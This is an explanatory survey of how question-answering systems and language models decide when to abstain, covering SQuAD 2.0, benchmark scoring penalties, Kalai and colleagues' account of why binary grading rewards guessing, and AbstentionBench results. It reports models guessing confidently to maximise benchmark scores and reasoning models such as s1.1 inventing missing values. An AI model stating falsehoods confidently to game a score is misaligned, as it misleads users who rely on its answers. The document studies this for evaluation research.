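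Suppose the probability p that a question is unanswerable is 0.45, and the system's expected score f on the question if it is answerable is 0.7. Abstaining has an expected score of 0.45, and answering has 0.55 × 0.7, or 0.385. The system should abstain even though the passage more likely than not contains an answer, because it might still choose the wrong words. At f = 0.7, the system should abstain whenever p is above 0.41. This threshold rises to 0.5 only if the system is certain to find the right span whenever there is one.

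This also means that no single threshold suits every question. When the passage contains the answer, a system may be almost certain to find a date but average an F1 of only 0.5 on a "why" question, where the answer's boundaries are less clear. The best threshold would be close to 0.5 for the date and 0.33 for the "why" question. A threshold tuned on the whole development set is a compromise between them.

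### Why the share of unanswerable questions matters

The policy works only if p is accurate for the questions the system will face. A system learns how common unanswerable questions are partly from its training data. In SQuAD 2.0, they make up 33.4% of the training set but 48.9% of the test set.

The correction is easiest with odds. An estimate of 0.35 corresponds to odds of 0.35 / 0.65, or 0.54, that the question is unanswerable. The training set has 0.50 unanswerable questions for every answerable one, while the test set has 0.96. Multiplying the odds by 0.96 / 0.50, or about 1.91, gives corrected odds of 1.03, which is a probability of about 0.51.

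At f = 0.7, a system using the original 0.35 would answer, but one using the corrected 0.51 would abstain. The calculation assumes that the two sets differ only in their mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

Tuning the threshold on the development set makes roughly this correction automatically, because about half of the development questions are unanswerable too. At f = 0.7, the best threshold for corrected estimates is 0.41, equivalent to about 0.27 for uncorrected ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that the difference in proportions may explain why a tuned threshold did better than choosing the most probable option. Sun and colleagues also found that the default threshold of 0.5 suited the training set but not the test set. When they adjusted U-Net to abstain more often, its overall F1 rose slightly.

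A threshold tuned this way can be badly wrong on other data. If only one in ten questions people asked a system were unanswerable, the same estimate of 0.35 would correspond to a probability of about 0.11. A system using a threshold suited to SQuAD 2.0 would then abstain on many questions it should have answered.

### Penalties for wrong answers

On an answerable question, SQuAD 2.0 scores both a wrong answer and an abstention as 0. A system can therefore expect a higher score by answering even when its answer is very likely wrong. If it is 95% sure that the passage contains an answer but has only a 10% chance of choosing the right span when there is one, answering has an expected score of 0.095 and abstaining has 0.05.

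A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that each wrong answer loses c points and that, as with exact match, an answer is either right or wrong, so f is the chance of being right if an answer exists. The overall chance of being right is then q = (1 − p)f. Answering has an expected score of q − c(1 − q), and the system should abstain when p is larger than this score.

For example, if p is 0.2 and f is 0.7, then q is 0.56. Without a penalty, the expected score is 0.56 for answering and 0.2 for abstaining, so the system should answer. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, the expected score for answering drops to 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12, and the system should abstain.

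| Chance of the right span if an answer exists (f) | Best threshold, no penalty | Best threshold, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 (never answer) |

### Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining

Many tests of language models are less favorable to abstention than SQuAD 2.0. They award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence.

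Their proof is that abstaining always earns 0, whereas any answer with some chance of being correct has an expected score above 0, so abstaining is never a model's best choice, whatever it believes about the right answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, and over thousands of questions such guesses give it a higher score than a more careful model.

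Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response that contains a falsehood. Letting a model search for information does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a better expected score than abstaining when the search finds no answer.

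OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible while minimizing wrong answers.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse their order. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 and the other model −4.

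Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t in their instructions. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t) points. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9.

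Some school examinations have long used penalties of this kind. The proposal is more unusual in announcing the penalty and building it into the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for false statements. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in practice, but that this harm varies too much between uses. Even an arbitrary target allows fair grading if it is in the instructions, because a model can adjust to it.

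The proof shows which behavior earns the highest score, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in actual models comes from benchmarks. OpenAI's summary says that evaluations do not directly cause false statements. Models can also abstain often despite the incentive to guess. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of the questions at a time when, by OpenAI's account, accuracy dominated the public rankings.

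*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading but adds other causes. One is training on human feedback that rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Another is that models cannot distinguish their own lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the question. If these causes matter, changing the benchmarks would only partly help. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also traces some errors to an earlier stage, when the model learns to predict the next word and some facts appear too rarely for it to learn them reliably.

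### Risk–coverage curves

The best threshold depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized, so a score at one threshold is a poor guide to how a system would do under a different penalty. A risk–coverage curve shows the results at all thresholds. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. At a very low threshold, the system answers only the questions it is most confident about, so coverage is low, and risk is also low if its confidence tracks accuracy. Raising the threshold increases coverage and usually risk.

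On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, 51.1% of questions have an answer, so a perfect system would have a risk of 0 up to that coverage. Any further answers would be wrong, raising its risk to 48.9% at full coverage.

The curve depends on how well a system ranks questions by confidence, not on the exact size of its estimates. Correcting every p for a different share of unanswerable questions, as in the step from 0.35 to 0.51, doesn't change the ranking, so the curve for a given test set stays the same and only the threshold for each point changes.

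The SimpleQA results give one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. gpt-5-thinking-mini had 48% coverage and a risk of 26 / 48, or 54%, while o4-mini had 99% coverage and 76% risk. These two points don't show which model is better at abstaining on questions it would get wrong. If o4-mini had answered only 48% of the questions, its risk would have been about 76% if they were chosen at random, but 50% if they included all the ones it got right. Its full curve would show its actual risk at that coverage.

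Curves can also cross, so that neither system is better at every level of coverage. Hu and colleagues made a closely related comparison, plotting precision (how good a system's answers are) against recall (how many of the available answers it finds). Their best system with the verifier had the highest precision when recall was below 80%, but above that the same reader without the verifier was slightly better.

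## What a high score on SQuAD 2.0 shows

When Rajpurkar and colleagues released SQuAD 2.0 in 2018, the best system was 23 F1 points behind people. The gap closed in ten months. The main steps appear on the official leaderboard, for which Stanford runs submitted systems on a secret test set.

| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Humans | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| May 2018 | DocQA with ELMo | 63.4 | 66.3 |
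| November 2018 | BERT | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| March 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA (several models combined) | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| July 2019 | UPM (one model) | 87.2 | 89.9 |
| June 2021 | IE-Net (several models combined) | 90.9 | 93.2 |

The March 2019 system was the first to beat the human score on both measures, though its lead in F1 was only 0.02 points. UPM was the first single model to do so. IE-Net was still at the top in May 2024, when the newest entries were eight months old and scored well below it.

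Beating the human score on SQuAD 2.0 means agreeing with the reference answers more often than a small group of other people did. The systems had an advantage because they had trained on 130,000 examples of how the dataset's crowdworkers choose answers and write unanswerable questions.

### Current models and doubtful labels

Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, tested newer language models on 10,000 questions from the development set. They instructed all the models to answer from the passage or abstain. They also fine-tuned three of the models, training them further on examples of the task. The table gives exact-match scores.

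| Model | Instructions only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4 | 94.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.3 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 90.9 |

Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, is far less capable than Claude Opus 4.6, but after fine-tuning it scored almost six points higher than Opus. It probably did so by learning the workers' habits, such as how many words they highlight, rather than by reading better.

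One question asks for an example of a route-planning problem that the solution to another such problem does not help solve. The reference answers are variants of "a round trip through all sites in Milan". A model that answers "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is right but scores 0. When Sekharan and colleagues had another language model accept answers that meant the same as a reference answer, Claude's score rose from 85.2 to 92.8.

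The same judge model also checked the answers that Claude and Gemini gave to questions labeled unanswerable. It received the passage, the question and the answer, but not the label, and accepted over 90% of the answers. Either many of the labels are wrong, or the judge mistook the same plausible wrong answers for correct ones as Claude and Gemini did. Sekharan and colleagues treat the result as disagreement with the labels, not as proof that they are wrong.

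Some of the labels are wrong, as the two hand checks of SQuAD 2.0 had already found. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) examined cases that their method got wrong on SQuAD 2.0 and three other datasets, and found incorrect labels in 26% of them.

A perfect reader would lose between 3.5 and 5.5 points on SQuAD 2.0 at the error rates found in the two hand checks, 7% and 10.9%. A difference of a few points between two systems that both score above 90 is therefore weak evidence of which one reads better.

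### What the question alone gives away

A high score could also come from clues in the wording of the questions. Asai and Choi tested this by training a classifier to label questions as answerable or unanswerable from the question alone. They compared it with systems that were also given the passage, using SQuAD 2.0 and two datasets of information-seeking questions. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

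| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 50.0 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Question only | 63.0 | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Full system | 94.1 | 82.5 | 79.4 |
| Agreement between two annotators | | 78.9 | 86.9 |

The classifier's gain over always choosing the most common label was about the same on SQuAD 2.0 (13.0 points) as on Natural Questions (13.8) and TyDi QA (12.0). Asai and Choi were nevertheless somewhat surprised that it reached only 63.0% on SQuAD 2.0, and they suggest that the crowdworkers succeeded in making unanswerable questions look like answerable ones. SQuAD 2.0 stands out more for the gain from seeing the passage, which was 31.1 points there and fewer than 10 on each of the other two.

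This is good evidence that systems with high scores on SQuAD 2.0 use the passage. A question-only test measures how well a system can score without the passage, but it cannot show how a system that has the passage makes its decisions. That system may still rely on the same clues in the wording of some questions.

*Natural Questions* and *TyDi QA* were harder partly because their questions came from people who wanted to know the answer, but there were other reasons too. Their documents were much longer, averaging 131 paragraphs in Natural Questions and 41 in TyDi QA, compared with one in SQuAD 2.0. The system for TyDi QA was basic. On Natural Questions, the annotators often disagreed, and the full system matched the labels more often than two annotators matched each other. All of these systems are now old, so the size of the gap is not a guide to current models.

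On Natural Questions, knowing when to abstain was about as large a problem as finding the right paragraph. The full system's F1 for short answers was 57.4, and a single human annotator scored 57.5. The system's score rose to 62.5 when Asai and Choi told it whether each question had a short answer, only a paragraph-length one, or none, to 62.4 when they gave it the right paragraph instead, and to 68.3 when they did both.

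*Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four versions of the open language model OLMo, given no passage and no training on the task, were right on 52% to 56% of SQuAD 2.0 questions but only 2% to 6% of the original SQuAD's. The SQuAD 2.0 scores are not much better than always responding "unanswerable", which would score about 50% on the development set.

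### Why real questions had no answer

To find out why so many real questions went unanswered, Asai, Choi and several native speakers sorted 800 of them by hand, 450 from Natural Questions and 350 from TyDi QA. The TyDi QA figures below combine five languages.

| Reason | Example | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article lacks the fact | "when is this is us season 2 released on dvd" | 25% | 61% |
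| The answer needs a longer explanation | the difference between a Bernese and a Swiss mountain dog | 20% | 7% |
| The answer is spread over several paragraphs or articles | "how many states in india have at least one international border" | 6% | 15% |
| The question is too vague or not a real question | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | 38% | 8% |
| False presupposition | "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" | 3% | 2% |
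| The annotator missed the answer | "who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day" | 8% | 7% |

The shares varied between languages. The article lacked the fact in 50% of the Russian examples and 74% of the Telugu ones, while 32% of the Russian examples and none of the Telugu ones required several paragraphs. The researchers at first agreed on the category for only about 70% of questions, and for over 90% after discussing the difficult cases. They sampled only questions for which every annotator had found no answer, so the table leaves out those on which annotators disagreed.

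Some kinds of unanswerable question were much easier to detect than others. On Natural Questions, the question-only classifier wrongly classified 8.5% of the vague questions as answerable, compared with 33.9% of the questions whose article lacked the needed fact. With the article included, the error rates were 7.2% and 24.1%. A system can therefore abstain correctly on many real queries just by detecting that they are badly formed.

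Questions about facts missing from the article were harder because the article often looked relevant. Asked "who sang the song angel of my life" and given an article that mentioned Billy Joel's song "My Life", the system confidently answered "Billy Joel". SQuAD 2.0's plausible answers are meant to provoke this kind of mistake, so the benchmark's design reflects a real problem. The error rate was 48.6% on questions where the annotator had missed an answer, but some of the answers counted as errors were correct because the system had found what the annotator overlooked.

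### Different kinds of unanswerable question

*A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* reports false presuppositions in 21.3% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions it analyzes, but they make up 3% or less of Asai and Choi's samples. The paper also applies the same categories to CoQA and QuAC, two datasets of conversations.

| What is wrong with the question | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
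| Nonsense built from names | 21.3% | 5.5% | 0% |
| False presupposition | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| About something the passage only mentions | 13.5% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Reasonable, but the information is missing | 16.1% | 71.2% | 60.0% |
| Asks for the opposite of what the passage says | 16.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing: the passage answers it | 10.9% | 6.8% | 40.0% |
| Number of questions | 230 | 73 | 5 |

CoQA has too few unanswerable questions to draw many conclusions from. The difference between SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC matters because a system trained on SQuAD 2.0 could become very good at spotting questions that conflict with the passage but still fail to notice when the passage lacks the information needed, as it does for most of QuAC's unanswerable questions.

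Systems trained on either SQuAD 2.0 or QuAC did badly on the other. On QuAC, a 2018 system had an F1 of 60.6 after training on QuAC and 34.3 after training on SQuAD 2.0. But QuAC's questions also form a conversation, and its answers are much longer, so the drop cannot be attributed to the unanswerable questions alone.

Sulem, Hay and Roth designed a cleaner test in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (2021). They took single sentences from a collection of texts with labeled events and asked when or where an event happened. If the sentence is "John was born in New York", they call "Where did John marry?" a competitive question, because the sentence names a place that could be mistaken for the answer. "When was John born?" is non-competitive, because the sentence mentions no time. A person would very easily see that the sentence answers neither question.

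A large version of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 correctly abstained on 78.4% of that benchmark's unanswerable questions, but on only 20.8% of the competitive and 28.5% of the non-competitive unanswerable questions in the other test set. Its F1 on answerable questions also fell, from 83.5 to 62.4. A general preference for answering cannot fully explain these results, because it would not by itself have lowered the score on answerable questions.

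The low score on non-competitive questions is more surprising. SQuAD 2.0's question writers always had to leave a plausible answer in the passage, so a system trained on their questions saw few passages that contained nothing of the right type. Sulem and colleagues partly fixed the problem by first training the model on pairs of sentences labeled as entailed, contradicted or neutral. It then abstained on 75.6% of the non-competitive questions and 46.4% of the competitive ones. Training on missing information, as distinct from contradiction, evidently helped, because the figures were only 47.2% and 26.0% when they merged "neutral" with "entailed" and the model learned only to recognize contradictions.

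The test has 734 short questions about times and places, many of which Sulem and colleagues edited by hand. It therefore shows that a skill failed to carry over to one simple setting, not how often systems would fail in use. The size of the drop also depends on the model. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, repeated the test with smaller versions of three models, again trained on SQuAD 2.0. RoBERTa, an improved BERT, abstained on 77.1% of the non-competitive questions, and even the small BERT abstained on 52.3%.

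Tran and Kretchmar also compared SQuAD 2.0 with SQuAD AGent, which has the same answerable questions but different unanswerable ones. Each unanswerable question in SQuAD AGent is paired with a passage found by searching for its answer. The table gives the three models' average rate of correct abstention.

| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions | SQuAD AGent's unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
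| SQuAD 2.0 | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| SQuAD AGent | 27.4% | 78.8% |

In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that questions paired with another paragraph were much easier than the workers' questions for systems that had trained on each kind. The new result shows that this depends on the training. Models that did well on the workers' questions after training on them missed more than half of the questions paired with another paragraph. For RoBERTa, the gap between the two kinds grew as training on SQuAD 2.0 continued, so more training made the model more specialized.

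The problem has persisted with newer models, at least for one method of detecting unanswerable questions. Lavi and colleagues trained a classifier on internal activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text, from Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The classifier detected about 87% of the unanswerable questions in datasets it was trained on, but its detection rate fell by an average of 30.2% on other datasets.

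They then tried a simpler method, subtracting the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones to get a direction, and measuring how far each new question's activations lay along it. This detected 82% to 84% of unanswerable questions in the original dataset, and performance fell by only 7.4% on other datasets. Adjusting the threshold for each dataset helped further. Different kinds of unanswerable question therefore seem to have something in common inside these models, even though a classifier fitted closely to one dataset also learns that dataset's peculiarities. However, the classifier transferred better to MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require several facts.

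### Deleting and corrupting the input

Another way to find out what a score measures is to damage the test and see whether the score falls. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained a small version of BERT separately on SQuAD 2.0 and on four other datasets. The SQuAD 2.0 model had an F1 of 75.6 on the undamaged test.

| Change to the test | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 |
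|---|---|
| None | 75.6 |
| Passage's sentences in random order | 70.5 |
| "Really", "definitely" or "actually" added to the question | 69.5 |
| Only the first half of the question | 36.4 |
| Only the first word of the question | 22.8 |

Sen and Saffari take the small drop in score when sentences are shuffled as a sign that the model does not need to follow the structure of the text. That seems right, but the questions may explain the small drop more than the model does. If one sentence contains the answer, a person could probably find it in a shuffled paragraph too. The drop when a filler word is added to the question is more worrying, because the question still means the same thing.

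They also found that models could answer some questions from the first half or even the first word. For SQuAD 2.0, this is weak evidence of a shortcut. Given half the question, the SQuAD 2.0 model scored 36.4, while a system that always abstained would score about 50 on the development set. The model kept only 48% of its full-question score, compared with 73% to 84% for the other four models. Its dependence on the full wording makes sense, since a single word often decides whether a SQuAD 2.0 question has an answer.

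Sen and Saffari also replaced the answers to some of the answerable training questions with random phrases. With half replaced, F1 on answerable questions fell only from 78.5 to 73.9, and with 90% replaced it was still 32.1. They conclude that a model can answer parts of the test without learning comprehension from correct examples. However, random errors follow no pattern, so a model can still learn a lot from the correct half, and BERT had already learned a lot about language in pretraining.

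Their clearest evidence of a shortcut concerns negation. They made every question in the test negative, for example by changing "Who was the Norse leader?" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader?", and counted abstaining as correct. The SQuAD 2.0 model abstained 97.9% of the time, but it could have done so without understanding negation. In its training set, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable, so the model could have learned to abstain whenever it saw these words. The experiment can't prove that it did, because it didn't include negative questions that have an answer. The clue also occurs in only about 5% of the unanswerable questions.

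### Whether the training makes systems harder to mislead

SQuAD 2.0 was partly a response to Jia and Liang's finding that a misleading sentence at the end of a passage could change a system's answer. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions helps. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on either the original SQuAD or SQuAD 2.0, then added similar misleading sentences to the passages of answerable questions.

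F1 fell by 21 to 25 points for models trained on the original SQuAD and by 23 to 27 points for those trained on SQuAD 2.0, but the SQuAD 2.0 models switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often. They did so on only 8% to 11% of the questions, compared with 25% to 29% for the other models. On another 15% to 21%, they switched from a right answer to abstaining. F1 gives 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so it doesn't show this improvement.

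When Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the F1 of models trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 16 to 19 points, compared with 21 to 25 for the others. The advantage also held on average across five other datasets. Training on unanswerable questions had taught the models to reject the misleading sentence, but not to answer from the correct one instead.

A second kind of added sentence exploited this tendency. For a question about which choice is typically left independent, the added sentence stated that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". This does not answer the question, and the real answer was still in the passage, but F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, mostly because the models now abstained. Tran and colleagues suggest that the models select the sentence that best matches the question and determine answerability from that sentence alone.

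Tran and Kretchmar attributed this habit to every question in the dataset having either one answer or none. They added an artificial second answer to about 20% of the answerable training questions and changed how training treats unanswerable ones. The average loss from the two kinds of added sentence fell from 40.7 points to 13.2. Without the second answers, the loss was 41.3, so they accounted for the improvement. The other change helped mainly with SQuAD AGent's questions. Together, the changes lowered the score on SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions by about five points and raised it on the unanswerable ones by five, so the overall score barely changed. Two systems with the same score on SQuAD 2.0 can therefore differ greatly in how easily an extra sentence misleads them.

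### The case for a narrow test

These results limit what a high score proves, but SQuAD 2.0's narrowness also makes failures easier to diagnose. When a system fails on a real query, the cause may be a bad search, a vague question or an annotator's mistake. SQuAD 2.0 removes most of these complications by giving the system one short paragraph and a question often only a word or two away from an answerable one.

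*To Answer or Not to Answer?* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the skill with a passage that gives the original planned release date of the video game *Twilight Princess*. A question that asks for the planned release date of "Australian Princess" instead has no answer. A system that gives the same year for both questions has ignored the changed word. Such a precise diagnosis is hard to make from naturally occurring questions.

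Evidence also suggests that progress on the leaderboard came from more than tuning systems to a particular test set. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote a new test set for the original SQuAD from the same kind of Wikipedia text and found no sign that years of reuse had inflated the scores. Systems had become better at this kind of question in general, but their average F1 was lower on other kinds of text, falling by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. These figures are for answerable questions only.

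A low score can also be informative, as long as wording is not the reason for it. Sekharan and colleagues cite an earlier test in which ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had an exact match of only 18.1% on SQuAD 2.0. Paraphrased answers could explain many failures on answerable questions, but not on unanswerable ones, where the model only has to abstain. If half of the questions were unanswerable, as in the development set, the model abstained correctly on at most 36% of the unanswerable ones.

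## Abstention in language models that write their own answers

A language model that writes its own answers has no separate output for "no answer". It may write "I don't know", ask for a missing detail, or point out that the question rests on a false assumption. It may also give an answer with warnings. Evaluators who score abstention in free text first have to decide which of these responses count as abstention.

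### Another model as judge

Some earlier tests used sentence similarity scores to detect refusals. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, argue that this misses many of the ways a model can abstain. They use a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as a judge. The judge receives the question, the response, any reference answers, and a label for whether the model should have abstained, and outputs "yes" or "no".

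The judge's instructions define abstention more broadly than giving no answer. Asking for clarification counts, and so does correcting a false premise. For example, "Leopards don't have wings" is an abstention if the question is whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. If a question is ambiguous, acknowledging the ambiguity and answering each reading also counts. So does an approximate answer to a question about current events, with a warning that the model's knowledge may be out of date.

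To check the judge, Kirichenko and colleagues labeled 300 responses by hand and discussed every disagreement. They used half the responses to improve the judge and the other half to test it and two larger models. In the table, precision is the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of real abstentions it found.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
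| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

They chose the smallest model as the judge because it was cheapest and missed the fewest abstentions. It still missed 17% of them, and the figures imply that it mistook about 9% of ordinary answers for abstentions. If the judge missed 17% of abstentions on every dataset, a model that always abstained correctly would score only 83%. But several models scored close to 100% on one dataset, so the judge must be much better at recognizing some kinds of abstention than others.

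The hand-labeled responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and did not include the math and science datasets, so the check did not test the judge on the reasoning models that produced the benchmark's most striking results. Showing the judge the correct label could also inflate the tested model's score, because the judge may count a vague response as abstention when abstaining was right and as an answer when answering was right.

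*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) adapts the same instructions but also counts "making assumptions" as abstention. A model that invents a missing number and openly calls it an assumption could therefore pass this test but fail the original.

The definition of abstention can also change how models compare. *DeclineCraft* (2026) separates responses that profess ignorance from those that deny the question's premise. When models answered unanswerable questions from memory, 32.4% of their responses were premise denials, and 9 of the 14 model families denied the premise more often than they professed ignorance. When the models received search results before answering, denials fell to 13.8% of responses, and only two families still denied the premise more often. Counting denials as abstentions would therefore raise some families' abstention rates far more than others'.

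### What AbstentionBench contains

Kirichenko and colleagues wanted a single test for the many situations in which a model should not give a definite answer. They searched 183 papers for suitable datasets, shortlisted 82, and reviewed each one. Their benchmark has more than 35,000 prompts from 20 datasets, some divided into subsets, and covers six kinds of question.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | "Which country will host 2050 Olympics?" |
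| False premise | "When did George Orwell write 'The Adventures of Tom Sawyer'?" |
| Stale (the answer may have changed since training) | the current audience score of a television series |
| Subjective | "Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor?" |
| Underspecified context | A counselor advised Betty and James. "Who wants to major in STEM?" |
| Underspecified intent | "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?" |

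SQuAD 2.0 is one of the datasets with underspecified context. One of its questions asks what the University of Chicago holds every February, but the passage describes annual events there in January, May and the summer. Others include QASPER, which has questions about computer science papers, and MediQ, which has medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues deleted all information about the patient.

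The SQuAD 2.0 prompt includes an instruction to use only the passage. Without it, a language model could answer some questions from memory, which was not a concern with systems that could only copy spans. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues left out *Natural Questions* because many of its supposedly unanswerable queries could be answered without the passage.

Three new datasets adapt popular tests of math and science. They keep the original problems and add a copy of each with everything before the final question deleted. One shortened problem reads only "How many bolts in total does it take?" Such questions are easy to produce and clearly unanswerable, but a person would rarely ask one in this form. A fourth dataset, Unanswerable Math Word Problems (UMWP), has more natural cases. In one, a man travels part of the way by train and the rest by car, but the problem does not give the total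 distance.

The 20 models include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and several sizes of Meta's open Llama models. Some are reasoning models, trained to write many intermediate steps before the final answer. These include OpenAI's o1 and two open models, s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill.

### Needless abstention

The benchmark's main measure is recall of abstention, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model can get perfect recall by never answering, so the benchmark also includes answerable questions and measures precision, the share of abstentions that are correct.

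Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions.

| System | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Cautious | 80 | 30 | 80% | 73% |
| Selective | 70 | 5 | 70% | 93% |

The selective system has the lowest recall, but the cautious system, which correctly abstains on 10 more questions than the selective one, also leaves 25 more answerable questions unanswered.

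Precision also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If the test had only 10 of them and still had 100 answerable questions, the selective system would abstain correctly 7 times and needlessly 5 times, so its precision would fall from 93% to 58% without any change in its behavior. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a sample of AbstentionBench in which 44.7% of the prompts are unanswerable. Unanswerable questions are probably far less common in ordinary use, so precision may be lower there than on the benchmark. The share of answerable questions on which a system abstains does not depend on how many unanswerable questions the test includes.

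In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets. Models rarely abstained needlessly on their test but often failed to abstain when they should have, so the researchers concentrated on recall.

### Size, accuracy and reasoning training

The table shows average results for some of the models. The second column is accuracy on answerable questions.

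| Model | Correct answers | Recall of abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 (Qwen 2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |

The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. Recall was nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknowable answers and close to zero on MediQ.

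Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion that size has almost no effect on abstention is too general. It fits the three Llama 3.1 models, the largest of which has about 50 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest but only two points more recall. But in Tülu 3, an open family of models tested on the same benchmark, the fully trained 70B version had a recall of 66% and the 8B version only 51%.

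Accuracy did not reliably predict abstention either. More accurate models tended to abstain more often when they should on the math problems with deleted context, but they tended to abstain less on FreshQA, whose unanswerable questions concern facts that changed after the models' training.

The clearest result is that reasoning training reduced recall of abstention. s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill are existing models given further training in reasoning, so comparing each with its original largely isolates the effect of that training. Accuracy rose by 5 points for s1.1 and 3 for DeepSeek R1 Distill, while recall of abstention fell by 28 and 20 points respectively. Recall also fell on the math and science datasets, the fields in which these models are supposed to be strongest.

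One problem is to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall, but the ladder's length is missing. s1.1 wrote that the problem "didn't state the length of the ladder". It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 meters, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and chose 6√2 meters per second. None of the options was "cannot be determined", which may have made a guess more likely. The question about bolts had no options, and s1.1 still took it to be about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

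When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), accuracy improved but abstention stayed the same or got worse. On science questions, o1's abstention recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. Effort made little difference on two sets of math problems.

Part of the drop for s1.1 may come from the test procedure. After cutting off the model's reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues inserted the words "Final Answer:", which encourage a definite reply. But they also found a small drop in the Tülu models, which were available at each stage of training. The last stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, lowered recall by one or two points.

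An earlier stage of Tülu's training, on examples of good responses, sharply lowered recall for questions with underspecified context. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included few such questions, which would have given the models little chance to learn that a question may lack the information needed to answer it.

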